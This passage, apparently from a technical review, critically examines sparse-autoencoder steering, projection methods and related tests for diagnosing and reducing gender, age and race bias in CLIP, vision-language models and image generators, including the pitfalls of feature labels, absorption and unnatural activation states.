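In PATA, the model chooses between desirable and offensive captions for photographs of people. On captions about age, one version of LLaVA had a perfect F1 score of 100 without the pictures and 93 with them, so it probably just chose the more polite caption.

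VLStereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical caption to one that contradicts the stereotype. The same LLaVA model preferred the stereotypical caption for 74.6% of the gender questions without the pictures and 59.2% with them. The language model evidently already has these preferences, and the pictures reduce them. Steering the vision encoder could remove at most the part of the score that depends on the picture.

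LLaVA needed the pictures to do well on UTKFace, a collection of portraits. Its F1 scores for recognising gender were between 32 and 34 without the pictures and about 97 with them. This makes UTKFace a valid test of vision. But because its questions are about a person's age, race and gender, it measures how well a model recognises each group, and a model that does this well could still associate women with nursing.

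### Steering with "fairness" features

Sasse and colleagues tried to reduce resolution bias by steering two versions of PaliGemma 2 that differ in image resolution. They used SAEs trained on the text model Gemma 2 and chose 12 features by hand based on their published labels, such as "the concept of fairness" and "references to gender equality and disparities". They tested each feature with five interventions (constant addition, two conditional forms of addition, clamping and conditional clamping) at strengths from −40 to 40.

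VisoGender has two subsets, one with a single person in each picture and one with two people. The researchers also made a misleading version of each by adding a false description to the question. For a picture of a male doctor with a female patient, the question might mention "a woman helping a man". These were the best results, where chance is 50%:

| Resolution | Subset | Intervention | Accuracy | Resolution bias |
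|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | One person | Clamping, −40 | 58.15% → 69.16% | −0.75 → −0.60 |
| 224 | Two people | Clamping, −40 | 61.68% → 64.85% | −0.14 → −0.01 |
| 224 | One person, misleading | Constant, +40 | 52.42% → 67.84% | −0.85 → +0.36 |
| 224 | Two people, misleading | Constant, +40 | 50.11% → 55.33% | −0.90 → +0.53 |
| 448 | One person | Constant, +40 | 54.63% → 70.93% | −0.89 → −0.03 |
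| 448 | Two people | Clamping, −40 | 57.14% → 65.76% | −0.57 → +0.11 |
| 448 | One person, misleading | Constant, +40 | 50.66% → 62.11% | −0.83 → −0.35 |
| 448 | Two people, misleading | Constant, +40 | 48.98% → 53.51% | −0.92 → −0.10 |

If men and women are equally common, the first row implies that the unsteered model chose the correct pronoun for about 95% of one gender and 21% of the other, because it used the same pronoun for most people. Steering raised these figures to about 99% and 39%, but the model still strongly preferred one pronoun. In the third row, accuracy went from 95% and 10% to about 50% and 86%, so steering replaced a preference for one pronoun with a weaker preference for the other. The fifth row is the most encouraging, because accuracy after steering was about 70% for both genders.

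Every row except the last comes from steering the same feature, number 7624, labeled "terms related to gender dynamics and equity". The best setting was −40 in three tests and +40 in four, although strengthening the feature should help and weakening it should hurt if it makes the model treat men and women more equally. The researchers' version of clamping adds the strength to the feature's current value, so −40 pushes the activation the opposite way unless the feature is already very active.

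Steering with a feature that responds to text about equality doesn't necessarily make a model impartial, and the feature may not keep that meaning on image tokens. If settings of −40 and +40 both reduced the bias on the same pictures, that would suggest a general disruption of the model's tendency to choose one pronoun. Sasse and colleagues report only the best setting for each test, so their results can't rule this out. All eight best settings were at the ends of the range, which also suggests strong disruption.

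The model's apparent preference for men might only be a preference for the letter A. It answered with the letter of an option, so the two would look the same if the male caption always came first. Swapping the order of the captions would test this.

Luck could also explain some of the gains, since the 12 features, five interventions and two extreme strengths alone give 120 combinations to choose from. The percentages are consistent with 441 pictures in the two-person subset. The best of 120 sets of random guesses on that many pictures would typically score about 56%, which is more than steering achieved with misleading prompts. On the one-person subset, which seems to have had 227 pictures, the best set would score about 58%. The steered model scored clearly higher there, so steering had some effect.

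For comparison, the researchers tried prompts that asked for a fair choice, one of which reminded the model that women can hold the same jobs as men. The best prompt left accuracy unchanged to the second decimal place in all eight tests. Prompting is a weak baseline here because, judging by their names, the models appear to be pretrained versions without much training in following instructions. That lack of training may also explain why PaliGemma did so badly on a subset where three LLaVA models scored between 96% and 99%. A comparison with random features would have been more informative.

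### Groups and stereotypes

A social bias links a group to something that doesn't follow from membership in it, such as a job, a character trait or a crime. A feature that reliably changes which pronoun a model chooses may simply represent gender, which isn't a bias in itself.

Pairs of pictures that differ only in apparent gender can measure this link as well as help find the features involved. If $d$ is the model's score for "nurse" minus its score for "doctor", the bias is the average difference within the pairs:

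$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[d(x_{\text{woman}})-d(x_{\text{man}})\right]$$

Suppose two features each reduce $B$ when ablated. In this invented example, the model is also asked to state the person's gender:

| Feature set to zero | Bias $B$ | Gender stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 96% |
| Feature 1 | 0.0 | 60% |
| Feature 2 | 0.1 | 95% |

Feature 1 represents gender. Ablating it removes the bias only because the model can no longer tell women from men. Feature 2 is a much better candidate for the link between gender and job, because a model without Feature 2 still recognises gender but hardly uses it to guess the job. The CLIP neuron that responded to both "Terrorism" and "Islam" might be a similar link, because it combines a group and a stereotype in one unit.

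Often the model may have no separate feature for a stereotype such as the link between women and nursing. The link could instead consist of weights in a later layer that raise the score for "nurse" whenever the feature for women is active. Ablation can then show that the feature for women contributes to the answer, but to remove the link, a developer would have to change the weights or add an intervention that applies only when the model is judging someone's job.

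Activation of a feature for a social group can reveal a stereotype on its own when the input contains no information about that group. For example, if the gender-neutral caption "a photo of a doctor" activates a feature for men, the model has made the association itself. When a photograph of a male doctor activates the same feature, the activation correctly describes the image, so it isn't enough to show a stereotype.

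### Features that recognise a group

The method of An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, targets features for groups. They trained SAEs on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder with 86,744 photographs of faces from FairFace, without using the labels for gender, age and race. They then used the labels to select features:

1. For each group, such as women, they kept the features that were active on at least 90% of its pictures.
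2. They removed any feature that also met this condition for another group, such as men.
3. From the rest, they chose the one with the highest average strength.

They set the chosen features to zero and mixed the SAE's reconstruction $\hat v$ with the original vector $v$:

$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

They mostly used an $\alpha$ of 0.6. The text encoder received the same treatment, with an SAE trained on captions of pictures of people.

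The test of CLIP used neutral captions to search 10,954 faces and measured bias with Max Skew, which compares each group's share of the top results with its share in a balanced collection. It reports the largest imbalance on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no imbalance. For captions about occupations, CLIP scored 33.5 (scores here are multiplied by 100), which corresponds to roughly two thirds of the results showing the same gender. Editing the image encoder reduced this to 21.5, and editing the text encoder reduced it to 16.2. In a larger CLIP model, editing the image encoder worked better, while editing the text encoder increased the skew for captions about activities from 23.2 to 26.9.

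The comparison with random features tells much more about the cause. These are the Max Skew scores for the image encoder at an $\alpha$ of 1:

| Bias measured | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

Turning off the features for age or race reduced the corresponding bias far more than turning off random features did. Turning off the gender features had almost no effect on gender bias beyond that of turning off random ones. Since unmodified CLIP scored 18.8 in a closely related test, most of the improvement in gender bias must come from using the SAE's reconstruction.

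A poor reconstruction can reduce skew without removing any stereotype. For example, a search that returned random faces from a balanced collection would have a skew close to 0. At an $\alpha$ of 1, CLIP's accuracy on ten easy image classes fell from 99.5% to 59.1%, so the search had probably become less selective overall. At 0.6, accuracy was still 97.5%, but turning off random features (a skew of 14.1) again worked nearly as well as turning off the gender features (13.9).

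The age features also reduced gender bias, plausibly because age and gender are linked. Men and women are unevenly distributed across FairFace's age groups, and An and colleagues found that 40% of the 25 age features they examined favoured one gender.

They also applied the method to VLMs. For InternVL2-8B, they report that it reduced gender disproportion by 40 to 50%. Gender disproportion is the share of questions for which the model's probability of answering "yes" differs significantly between pictures of men and women. The detailed results for LLaVA-1.5 are more modest. At an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the share fell from 35.0% to 32.5% for occupations and from 71.4% to 61.9% for skills. These figures are consistent with one fewer occupation out of 40 and two fewer skills out of 21. Larger reductions at an $\alpha$ of 1 came with a large drop in general performance. The share could also fall without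 any reduction in bias if the answers became noisier, since noise makes a difference less likely to be significant.

Another test used ambiguous questions whose correct answer is that the picture doesn't provide enough information. InternVL2's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age. But the choice of features hardly mattered here either. At $\alpha = 1$, turning off the gender features and turning off the age features gave identical accuracies, 87.87% on gender questions and 48.51% on age questions, which with about 3,000 questions of each kind means exactly the same number of correct answers. Unless someone copied the figures from one table to the other, the reconstruction probably caused the change. A model that always declined to answer would get every ambiguous question right, so the test also needs questions that can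 be answered from the picture.

### Bias in neutral captions

Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, edit only CLIP's text embeddings. There, a gender feature that is active on a gender-neutral caption is direct evidence that CLIP associates the caption with that gender. In a set of 100 professions, they found that gender-neutral captions, such as "a photo of a doctor", lay among the captions about men and apart from those about women.

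They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 8.5 million captions. To decide which features to change, they give every feature two scores between 0 and 1:

- The content score $C_j$ is the share of neutral captions on various subjects that activate feature $j$ less strongly than the query does.
- The bias score $B_j$ is high if the feature is unusually strong on captions about one group, such as "a photo of a man", compared with both the neutral captions and captions about the other groups.

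The new strength depends on the difference between the scores:

$$M_j=(1+C_j-B_j)^2,\qquad f'_j=M_jf_j+(1-M_j)m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the feature's median strength on the neutral captions. In an invented example for "a photo of a doctor", a feature for medicine has a content score of 0.95 and a bias score of 0.05, so $M$ is 3.61. If its median is 0.2, its strength rises from 2 to 6.70. A feature for men has a content score of 0.60 and a bias score of 0.98, so $M$ is 0.38. If its median is 0.1, its strength falls from 0.8 to 0.37.

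This method therefore boosts the subject of the query as well as weakening the group. Guimard and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the larger of two CLIP models. When CLIP had to recognise blond hair in men and women, weakening the bias features alone raised worst-group accuracy from 78.0% to 81.2%, and the full method raised it to 82.4%. On Waterbirds, weakening them alone raised it from 39.6% to 44.5%, while the full method raised it to 62.4%. The blond-hair result is better evidence that the selected bias features mattered, because weakening them produced most of the gain.

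They also searched for faces with stereotyped queries such as "a photo of a criminal". The scores below are KL divergences, which measure how far the mix of groups in the top 500 results is from the target and are 0 when the two match:

| Method | Gender, smaller CLIP | Gender, larger CLIP | Race, smaller CLIP | Race, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | 0.114 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.335 | 0.034 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
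| SEM, told which bias | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.231 | 0.194 |
| SEM, not told | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.146 |
| BendVLM | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.106 |

Orthogonal projection removes from the query the directions of captions about the groups. It did much better than SEM on gender in the larger model but more than doubled the imbalance in the smaller one. SEM was more consistent, though its gains were modest. BendVLM produced by far the most balanced results, but it needs labelled reference pictures.

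SEM can also run without being given a specific bias to remove. This version weakens everything that isn't clearly relevant to the query, and for race it worked better than the version that looks for racial features. It doesn't identify the cause of the imbalance, though that may not matter to a developer who wants fairer search results.

To check whether SEM's features separate gender from profession better than ordinary embeddings do, Guimard and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions, then tried to predict gender from its scores. They define disentanglement as:

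$$D=1-\frac{a_{\text{via profession}}-a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{direct}}-a_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy. If gender can be predicted with 98% accuracy from the embedding and 90% from the profession scores, and chance is 50%, then $D$ is only 0.17. SAE features scored 1.7 to 2.6 times as high as ordinary embeddings for gender and more than five times as high for race. Every profession had the same number of examples from each group, so the link didn't come from the classifier's training data. However, the SAE space has many more dimensions, which might itself make it easier for a classifier to ignore gender.

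By one of the study's measures, a method succeeds if it makes "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor" more alike. SEM raised their similarity from 0.956 to 0.974. For someone who searches for a female doctor, this change removes information rather than correcting a stereotype. The better goal is for "a photo of a doctor" to be equally close to both captions, while those two remain distinct.

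### Coordinates and subspaces

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that bias is spread much more widely than assumed by methods that edit only a few units. They examined SFID, an earlier method that finds the 100 coordinates of a CLIP embedding that best predict an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. The CLIP embeddings they analyzed have 512 coordinates.

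They first checked whether gender, age and race had separate coordinates. Of the top 100 coordinates for each, gender and race shared 37, gender and age shared 31, and age and race shared 20. They describe this as severe entanglement, but two random sets of 100 would share about 20, so only the overlaps involving gender are larger than chance. The top 100 coordinates for gender also changed between datasets, with only 40 in common between two collections of pictures of people.

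Their strongest evidence comes from trying to read gender from the edited embeddings. For comparison, they developed SPD, which trains a classifier to predict gender, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains. If the rows of $U$ are the removed directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the edited embedding is:

$$x'=x-U^{\top}Ux$$

SPD then adds the same neutral value back for every picture. After each edit aimed at gender, the researchers trained new classifiers on photographs from FairFace:

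| Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID, 100 coordinates | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| SPD, 1 direction | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SPD, 5 directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| SPD, 10 directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

Replacing a fifth of the coordinates hardly affected the classifier's accuracy, but removing five well-chosen directions brought it much closer to chance. Gender was unusually easy to isolate, whereas removing ten directions for age also lowered accuracy on gender to 55.5% and on race to 30.8%.

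SAE features are directions, so the argument against coordinates doesn't rule them out. But the result for a single direction suggests that ablating one gender feature will leave most of the information in place. An and colleagues found the same with their method. Classifiers could still recognise gender with 95.2% accuracy after it was applied, compared with 95.9% before. Several features together span a subspace, so ablating a larger set might remove as much as SPD does, but finding all of them would be difficult.

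However, Zhao and colleagues located information about gender, and their tests suggest that removing it has little to do with reducing biased behaviour. They had CLIP predict the occupations of people in photographs and calculated how much more often it predicted each of 52 occupations for one group than for the other. The average difference was 11.60 percentage points for unmodified CLIP, 10.15 with SFID and 9.94 with SPD. In image searches with gender-neutral captions, the skew fell from 0.172 to 0.074 with SFID and 0.070 with SPD. The two methods reduced bias by nearly the same amount, although one had left gender almost fully readable and the other had removed much of it.

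A classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from an embedding is a poor measure of social bias, because the model may not use all the information the classifier can find. A debugging method that removed only the link between gender and occupation would be a success, but it would leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

### Closed-form methods

Removing a subspace doesn't require repeated training. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) computes the edit directly from a few captions, which is the orthogonal projection in the comparison with SEM. If the columns of $A$ are the embeddings of captions that name the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", the projection matrix is:

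$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

Multiplying a caption's embedding by $P_0$ removes everything that points along those directions. A refined version uses pairs of captions that differ only in the attribute, such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor". It collects the differences between their embeddings in a matrix $Z$ and computes:

$$P=P_0(I+\lambda ZZ^{\top})^{-1}$$

The second factor shrinks each direction according to how much the pairs differ along it. If the total squared difference along a direction is 9 and $\lambda$ is 1, that direction shrinks to one tenth of its size. Directions along which the pairs agree keep their full size.

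Orthogonal projection takes far less compute than training an SAE, and anyone can inspect the captions that define the edit. But captions about men and women also contain information about people and photographs, so the edit can remove more than gender. In Guimard and colleagues' test with professions, orthogonal projection left the gendered captions with a similarity of 0.415 to the neutral caption for the same profession, compared with 0.878 for SEM. Their SAE apparently removed gender with less damage to the information about profession.

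Naming the right attribute doesn't guarantee success either. On UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues found the same problem with orthogonal projection as with PRISM. Even with the correct names of both misleading cues, worst-group accuracy was 20.97%, below the score for unedited embeddings. That test didn't involve social groups, but age and gender overlap, so the same problem is a reasonable concern for them. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) defines the problem to include combinations of attributes, such as gender and skin tone, and looks for a new embedding for either an image or a text.

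For debugging, a projection can test whether gender as a whole contributes to an answer. If a query for "a trustworthy person" still returns mostly men after the projection, either something other than gender is the cause or the captions missed part of the concept. If the results become balanced, the projection doesn't show whether clothing, facial hair or something else connected men with trustworthiness. SAE features could narrow down the possibilities.

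### Image generators

An image generator has to give every person it draws an apparent gender, age and skin colour, even if the prompt mentions none of them. Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text encoder's representation of the prompt. A stereotype can therefore come from the text encoder, which may represent "engineer" as partly male, or from the network that draws the picture, which may have learned that engineers in photographs are usually men.

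Steering a gender feature in such a model should change the person in the picture. That would show that the feature controls apparent gender, and the generator needs this control to follow a request for a woman. The stereotype appears without steering, when a neutral prompt such as "a person who works as an engineer" activates a feature for men. If this already happens in the text encoder, the association comes at least partly from there. If it happens only in the drawing network, editing the prompt's embedding is unlikely to solve the problem.

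An and colleagues cite earlier studies in which SAEs reduced bias in diffusion models. Zhao and colleagues tested their projection method, SPD, which uses no SAE, on Stable Diffusion XL and CoDi. For each of 83 occupations, they generated ten pictures from a neutral prompt and calculated the share of the more common gender. With SPD, the average share fell from 83.3% to 78.7% for Stable Diffusion XL and from 84.9% to 81.2% for CoDi.

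The lowest realistic score is 62% rather than 50%. If a generator chose each person's gender by coin toss, many sets of ten would still be uneven, and the more common gender would make up 62% of a set on average. SPD closed about a fifth of the gap to 62% for Stable Diffusion XL and a sixth for CoDi. The score also doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a general preference. A generator that drew 80% women for every occupation would get the same result as one that drew mostly male engineers and female nurses.

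When prompts specified a gender, the generators followed them more often with SPD. The share of pictures with the wrong gender fell from 2.4% to 0.8% for Stable Diffusion XL and from 5.5% to 2.5% for CoDi. Users would want this, but it doesn't fit the idea that SPD works by removing gender from the prompt, which should have made these errors more common. SPD must have left the words "man" and "woman" clear enough for the generators to follow. With an older method, DeAR, Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong gender in 45% of the pictures. Nearly all the errors affected the same gender, so it was drawing almost everyone as the other gender regardless of the request.

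These figures also depend on BLIP-2, the VLM that labeled each person's gender. If BLIP-2 labels people as women because they wear a nurse's uniform, the figures will show a stereotype even where the generated face is ambiguous. Having people label a sample of the images would show how much of the skew comes from the generator.

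## Why a steering result can mislead

The label on an SAE feature can distort a diagnosis, much as a labelling model such as BLIP-2 can distort a measurement of bias. The feature may also cover only part of the concept, or steering may put the model in a state that no picture would produce. Even in a well-run experiment, steering can correct an answer without revealing why it was wrong.

### Labels describe when a feature is active

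A label based on a feature's top images may not predict the effect of steering it. For example, steering LLaVA-NeXT-8B's chair feature produced a story about a chairman. Two studies from 2026 examined this mismatch in detail, but both used text-only models, so their figures may not hold for VLMs.

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering that one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose a grid of tests that also covers other strengths, several features at once, and random directions. One feature of Gemma 2 2B had a label about AI disclaimers, such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". They asked the model about its interests while subtracting a vector in the feature's direction that was about a quarter as long as a typical activation. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%,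 as expected from the label. But the share using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gives no reason to expect. The vocabulary was as varied as before, so the text hadn't simply broken down.

The label may still describe the feature's activity correctly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the direction from every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive, so the "we" may be an effect of the opposite direction. A similar result in Qwen3-1.7B was much less clear. Strengthening a disclaimer feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% and made the answers contemplative, but only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repetition and varied wording. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no other convincing case, so it is unknown how often labels miss an effect like this.

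The usual test for broken text looks for loops and very short answers. In their grid, it found no problems at some settings where word variety had fallen to about a third of normal. Measuring word variety and reading some of the answers would catch this.

In the other study, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether ablating a feature has the same effect every time. They ablated single features of Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts each and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes in context $i$, the average similarity over $n$ contexts is:

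$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k)$$

A feature that always promotes "France" would have a $C$ near 1. A feature that helps the model copy a word would promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its $C$ would be low even though it does the same job both times.

Few features had consistent effects. Of 10,632 features linked to the countries of cities, only 25 had effects that were mostly in one direction, as did only 3 of 239 features linked to copying, lookup, rule-following and translation. Some of these features were still essential. Ablating nine of them together reduced accuracy on a lookup task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active random features left it at 93.6% on average. These counts depend partly on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose, and all the features came from one layer of one model.

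A feature in CLIP that passes on whatever word is written on an object would probably behave like the copying features. Ablating it would lower the score for "mouse" on one picture and for "piggy bank" on another, so a test that tracked only "mouse" would miss most of the effect. Tracking the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score for each picture is safer. Variation between contexts may also partly explain why the gender-equity feature in *debiaSAE* worked best at opposite strengths in different tests.

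### Split and absorbed concepts

SAEs often divide a concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Splitting is easy to handle if both parts are recognisable, because someone testing whether the first letter matters can ablate both.

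Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one concept always comes with a more general one. For example, every harbour contains water. Suppose "water" and "harbour" each have a strength of 1 and directions of length 1 at right angles. If an SAE has a separate feature for each, its L1 penalty on a harbour picture is 2λ. It could instead learn a "harbour" feature that points halfway between the two directions. That feature alone reproduces the activation exactly, at a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The "water" feature then becomes inactive on harbours but still responds to lakes and rivers.

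This can lead to a wrong diagnosis in two ways. Ablating "water" has no effect on harbour pictures, so water seems irrelevant to the errors there. Ablating "harbour" also removes the water, so a researcher may attribute an error to the harbour when the water caused it.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature appeared to represent words that start with "S", but it was inactive on "short". Instead, a feature for the word "short" was active, and its direction included a small first-letter component. This component was only about a fifth as large as in the "S" feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so the two contributed similar amounts. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter component from the feature's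 direction and repeated the ablation.

The same test would work for the harbour. If ablating the "harbour" feature no longer has an effect once the water component is removed from its direction, the water caused the error. This test requires an independent estimate of the water direction, which a simple classifier trained on labelled pictures can provide. Such a classifier can also reveal absorption by detecting water in pictures where the "water" feature is inactive.

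Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't solve it. They warn that absorption makes features unreliable for tracking bias. For example, a feature for women could be inactive on pictures of nurses because a "nurse" feature has absorbed it. Ablating the feature for women would then seem to show that gender plays no role.

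Image encoders also have overlapping and nested concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compares SAEs trained on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4's image encoder, and suggests that absorption depends little on how general or specific the concepts are. In CLIP, a single concept, "pool", covered both swimming pools and billiards tables because they share a word. Someone who named that feature based on a few pictures of swimming pools would misunderstand its effect on a picture of a bar.

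### Concepts that the SAE leaves out

SAE training favours features that reconstruct the activation well, which may not be the features that determine the answer. Suppose the activation for a picture of a bird contains a "sand" feature with a strength of 5 and a "bill shape" feature with a strength of 0.5, at right angles to each other. Leaving out the sand would add 25 to the squared error, while leaving out the bill would add only 0.25, so an SAE with room for only one would keep the sand. But if the model multiplies the sand by 0.1 and the bill by 4 when it scores the species, the sand adds 0.5 to the score and the bill adds 2, so the list of features would be missing the more influential cue.

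Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, call this mismatch the reconstruction-vs-task saliency gap. They studied it with Visual Sparse Steering, which tries to improve CLIP's classifications without labels. It multiplies all the active SAE features of a picture by the same factor $\gamma$, decodes them, and adds the resulting change to CLIP's activation $x$ with a weight of $\lambda$. Before a final rescaling, the result is:

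$$x'=x+\alpha(x-b)+\alpha(\hat x-x),\qquad \alpha=\lambda(\gamma-1)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $b$ is close to the average activation. The method therefore moves each picture's activation away from the average, apart from an error term. Subtracting the average would do nearly the same without an SAE, so an improvement is weak evidence about any individual feature.

To estimate how much a better choice of features could help, they ran a controlled test with information that a normal user wouldn't have. For each test picture, they used DINOv2 to find 50 similar training pictures and divided these into two groups by their true labels. They then steered towards the features typical of one group and away from those typical of the other. They also tried labels predicted by CLIP, and a version that used CLIP's activations directly. These are the results for the larger of two CLIP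 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes:

| Method | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 63.96% | |
| All active features strengthened equally | 68.08% | 4.12 |
| Selected features, CLIP's labels | 79.14% | 15.18 |
| No SAE, CLIP's labels | 78.97% | 15.01 |
| Selected features, true labels | 85.40% | 21.44 |
| No SAE, true labels | 84.12% | 20.16 |

Chatzoudis and colleagues report the 21.44-point gain as an upper bound and conclude that SAEs contain enough useful features and that the difficulty is selecting them. However, steering without an SAE gained almost as much, so most of the improvement must come from the similar pictures and their labels. With the smaller CLIP model on Tiny-ImageNet, steering without an SAE reached 80.38%, compared with 73.27% with one. The experiment shows that SAE features can express a useful direction, but it is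 only indirect evidence that the features most important for reconstruction are the wrong ones for the task.

An SAE can also fail on a whole type of picture. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three datasets, including one of birds. On the bird pictures, its squared error was 1.93 times that of guessing the average activation, and steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. They therefore propose skipping steering when a picture's reconstruction error is too high. The same check makes sense before a diagnosis, but a low error doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction contains the decisive cue. In the example with the sand and the bill, the SAE that omits the bill still captures 99% of the total. A simple classifier can test for a particular cue. The SAE has lost the bill if the classifier can recognise it from the original activation but not from the reconstruction.

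### Biases without a feature

A better SAE won't help if a bias has no feature of its own, as may be true of the link between women and nursing. The cause is even harder to find if a later layer favours "nurse" only when features for women and for medical uniforms are both active. Suppose the score for "nurse" minus the score for "doctor" includes the term:

$$2\times\text{woman}\times\text{uniform}$$

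For a woman in a uniform, with both features at strength 1, this adds 2. Ablating either feature removes the full 2, so each looks like the entire cause. Attribution also assigns 2 to each, for a total of 4, twice the actual effect.

The solution is to vary both cues, using pictures of men and women in uniforms and in ordinary clothes. If the preference for "nurse" appears only for women in uniforms, the bias is in how the model combines the two features. Steering can then confirm that both features are involved, but finding where the model combines them requires examining the later layers. Failing to find a stereotype feature is therefore no evidence that the model is unbiased.

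### States that no picture produces

Clamping a feature far above its normal range can change an answer even if the feature plays no part in the model's ordinary mistakes.

A steering intervention can activate a hidden pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this a pernicious divergence. The result can still match the researcher's hypothesis perfectly, and the pathway may also have effects that the test questions don't reveal.

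Other unnatural states are harmless. In the toy model, the waterbird score is the average of the second and third numbers, so adding 1 to the second and subtracting 1 from the third doesn't change the score. Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those altered by three common techniques, including SAE reconstruction, and found that each technique produced differences beyond natural variation. They stress that these differences alone don't invalidate the methods. Whether a difference is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

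Keeping each feature within its normal range reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Grant and colleagues give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1, which includes the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each number is within its normal range. Likewise, strengthening a pier feature on a picture of an empty beach produces a pier without the posts and shadows that usually accompany it.

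One check for general disruption is to measure how far the intervention moves the activation and compare this with the natural variation between inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for the language model Gemma 3, at the position thought to hold the model's confidence and at the position after it. The interventions distorted the activations at both positions by similar amounts but had very different effects on the confidence the model stated. This makes general disruption a less likely explanation but, contrary to the paper's claim, doesn't fully rule it out, because the model may not use the second position for this answer.

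Researchers have also tried to keep the altered activations natural. Suppose the activations for different colours form a ring, with red opposite cyan. Steering in a straight line from red to cyan passes through the middle of the ring, where no colour lies. The method in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) follows the ring instead. Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the intervention less accurate, but they describe it as a first step. The penalty isn't a ready solution for SAE steering because it applies to a different technique, which learns directions for variables the researcher defined in advance.

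With a multimodal model, the simplest safeguard is often to edit the picture. Adding a pier to a beach scene also changes everything that goes with the pier in a consistent way. If the edited picture causes the same error as steering, the error probably doesn't depend on the model being in an unnatural state.

### Offsetting an error

If steering a feature changes the model's answer, that doesn't prove the feature caused the original answer. Steering can offset an error that arose elsewhere in the model, as adding to the first neuron did in the sparrow example. For the same reason, steering in the Bolivia case was weak evidence about prior knowledge.

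In another invented case, a researcher gives a VLM a photograph of a woman in a white coat with a small badge that reads "Doctor" and asks whether she is a doctor or a nurse. The VLM outputs "nurse". The feature for the word on the badge has a strength of 1, compared with 3 when a badge is large and clear. When the researcher raises the strength to 3, the output changes to "doctor".

One explanation is that the vision encoder barely registered the badge. The other is that the model associates women with nursing and the stronger badge outweighed the stereotype. Let $d$ be the score for "nurse" minus the score for "doctor", and $s$ the strength of the badge feature. If the badge was too faint, the formula might be $d=1.5-s$ for everyone. If the model has a stereotype, it might be $d=1.5-s$ for women and $d=-0.5-s$ for men. The two explanations then predict:

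| Photograph | Badge too faint | Stereotype about women |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, badge at 1 | 0.5, nurse | 0.5, nurse |
| Woman, badge raised to 3 | −1.5, doctor | −1.5, doctor |
| Man, badge at 1 | 0.5, nurse | −1.5, doctor |
| Man, badge raised to 3 | −1.5, doctor | −3.5, doctor |

The explanations differ in the third row, an unsteered photograph of a man with the same coat, badge and surroundings. If the model calls him a nurse too, the faint badge explains the error, but if it calls him a doctor, gender affects the answer. Testing more steering strengths on photographs of women wouldn't help, because the first two rows are identical. A sharper photograph of the badge wouldn't help either, because a clearly visible badge would also outweigh the stereotype.

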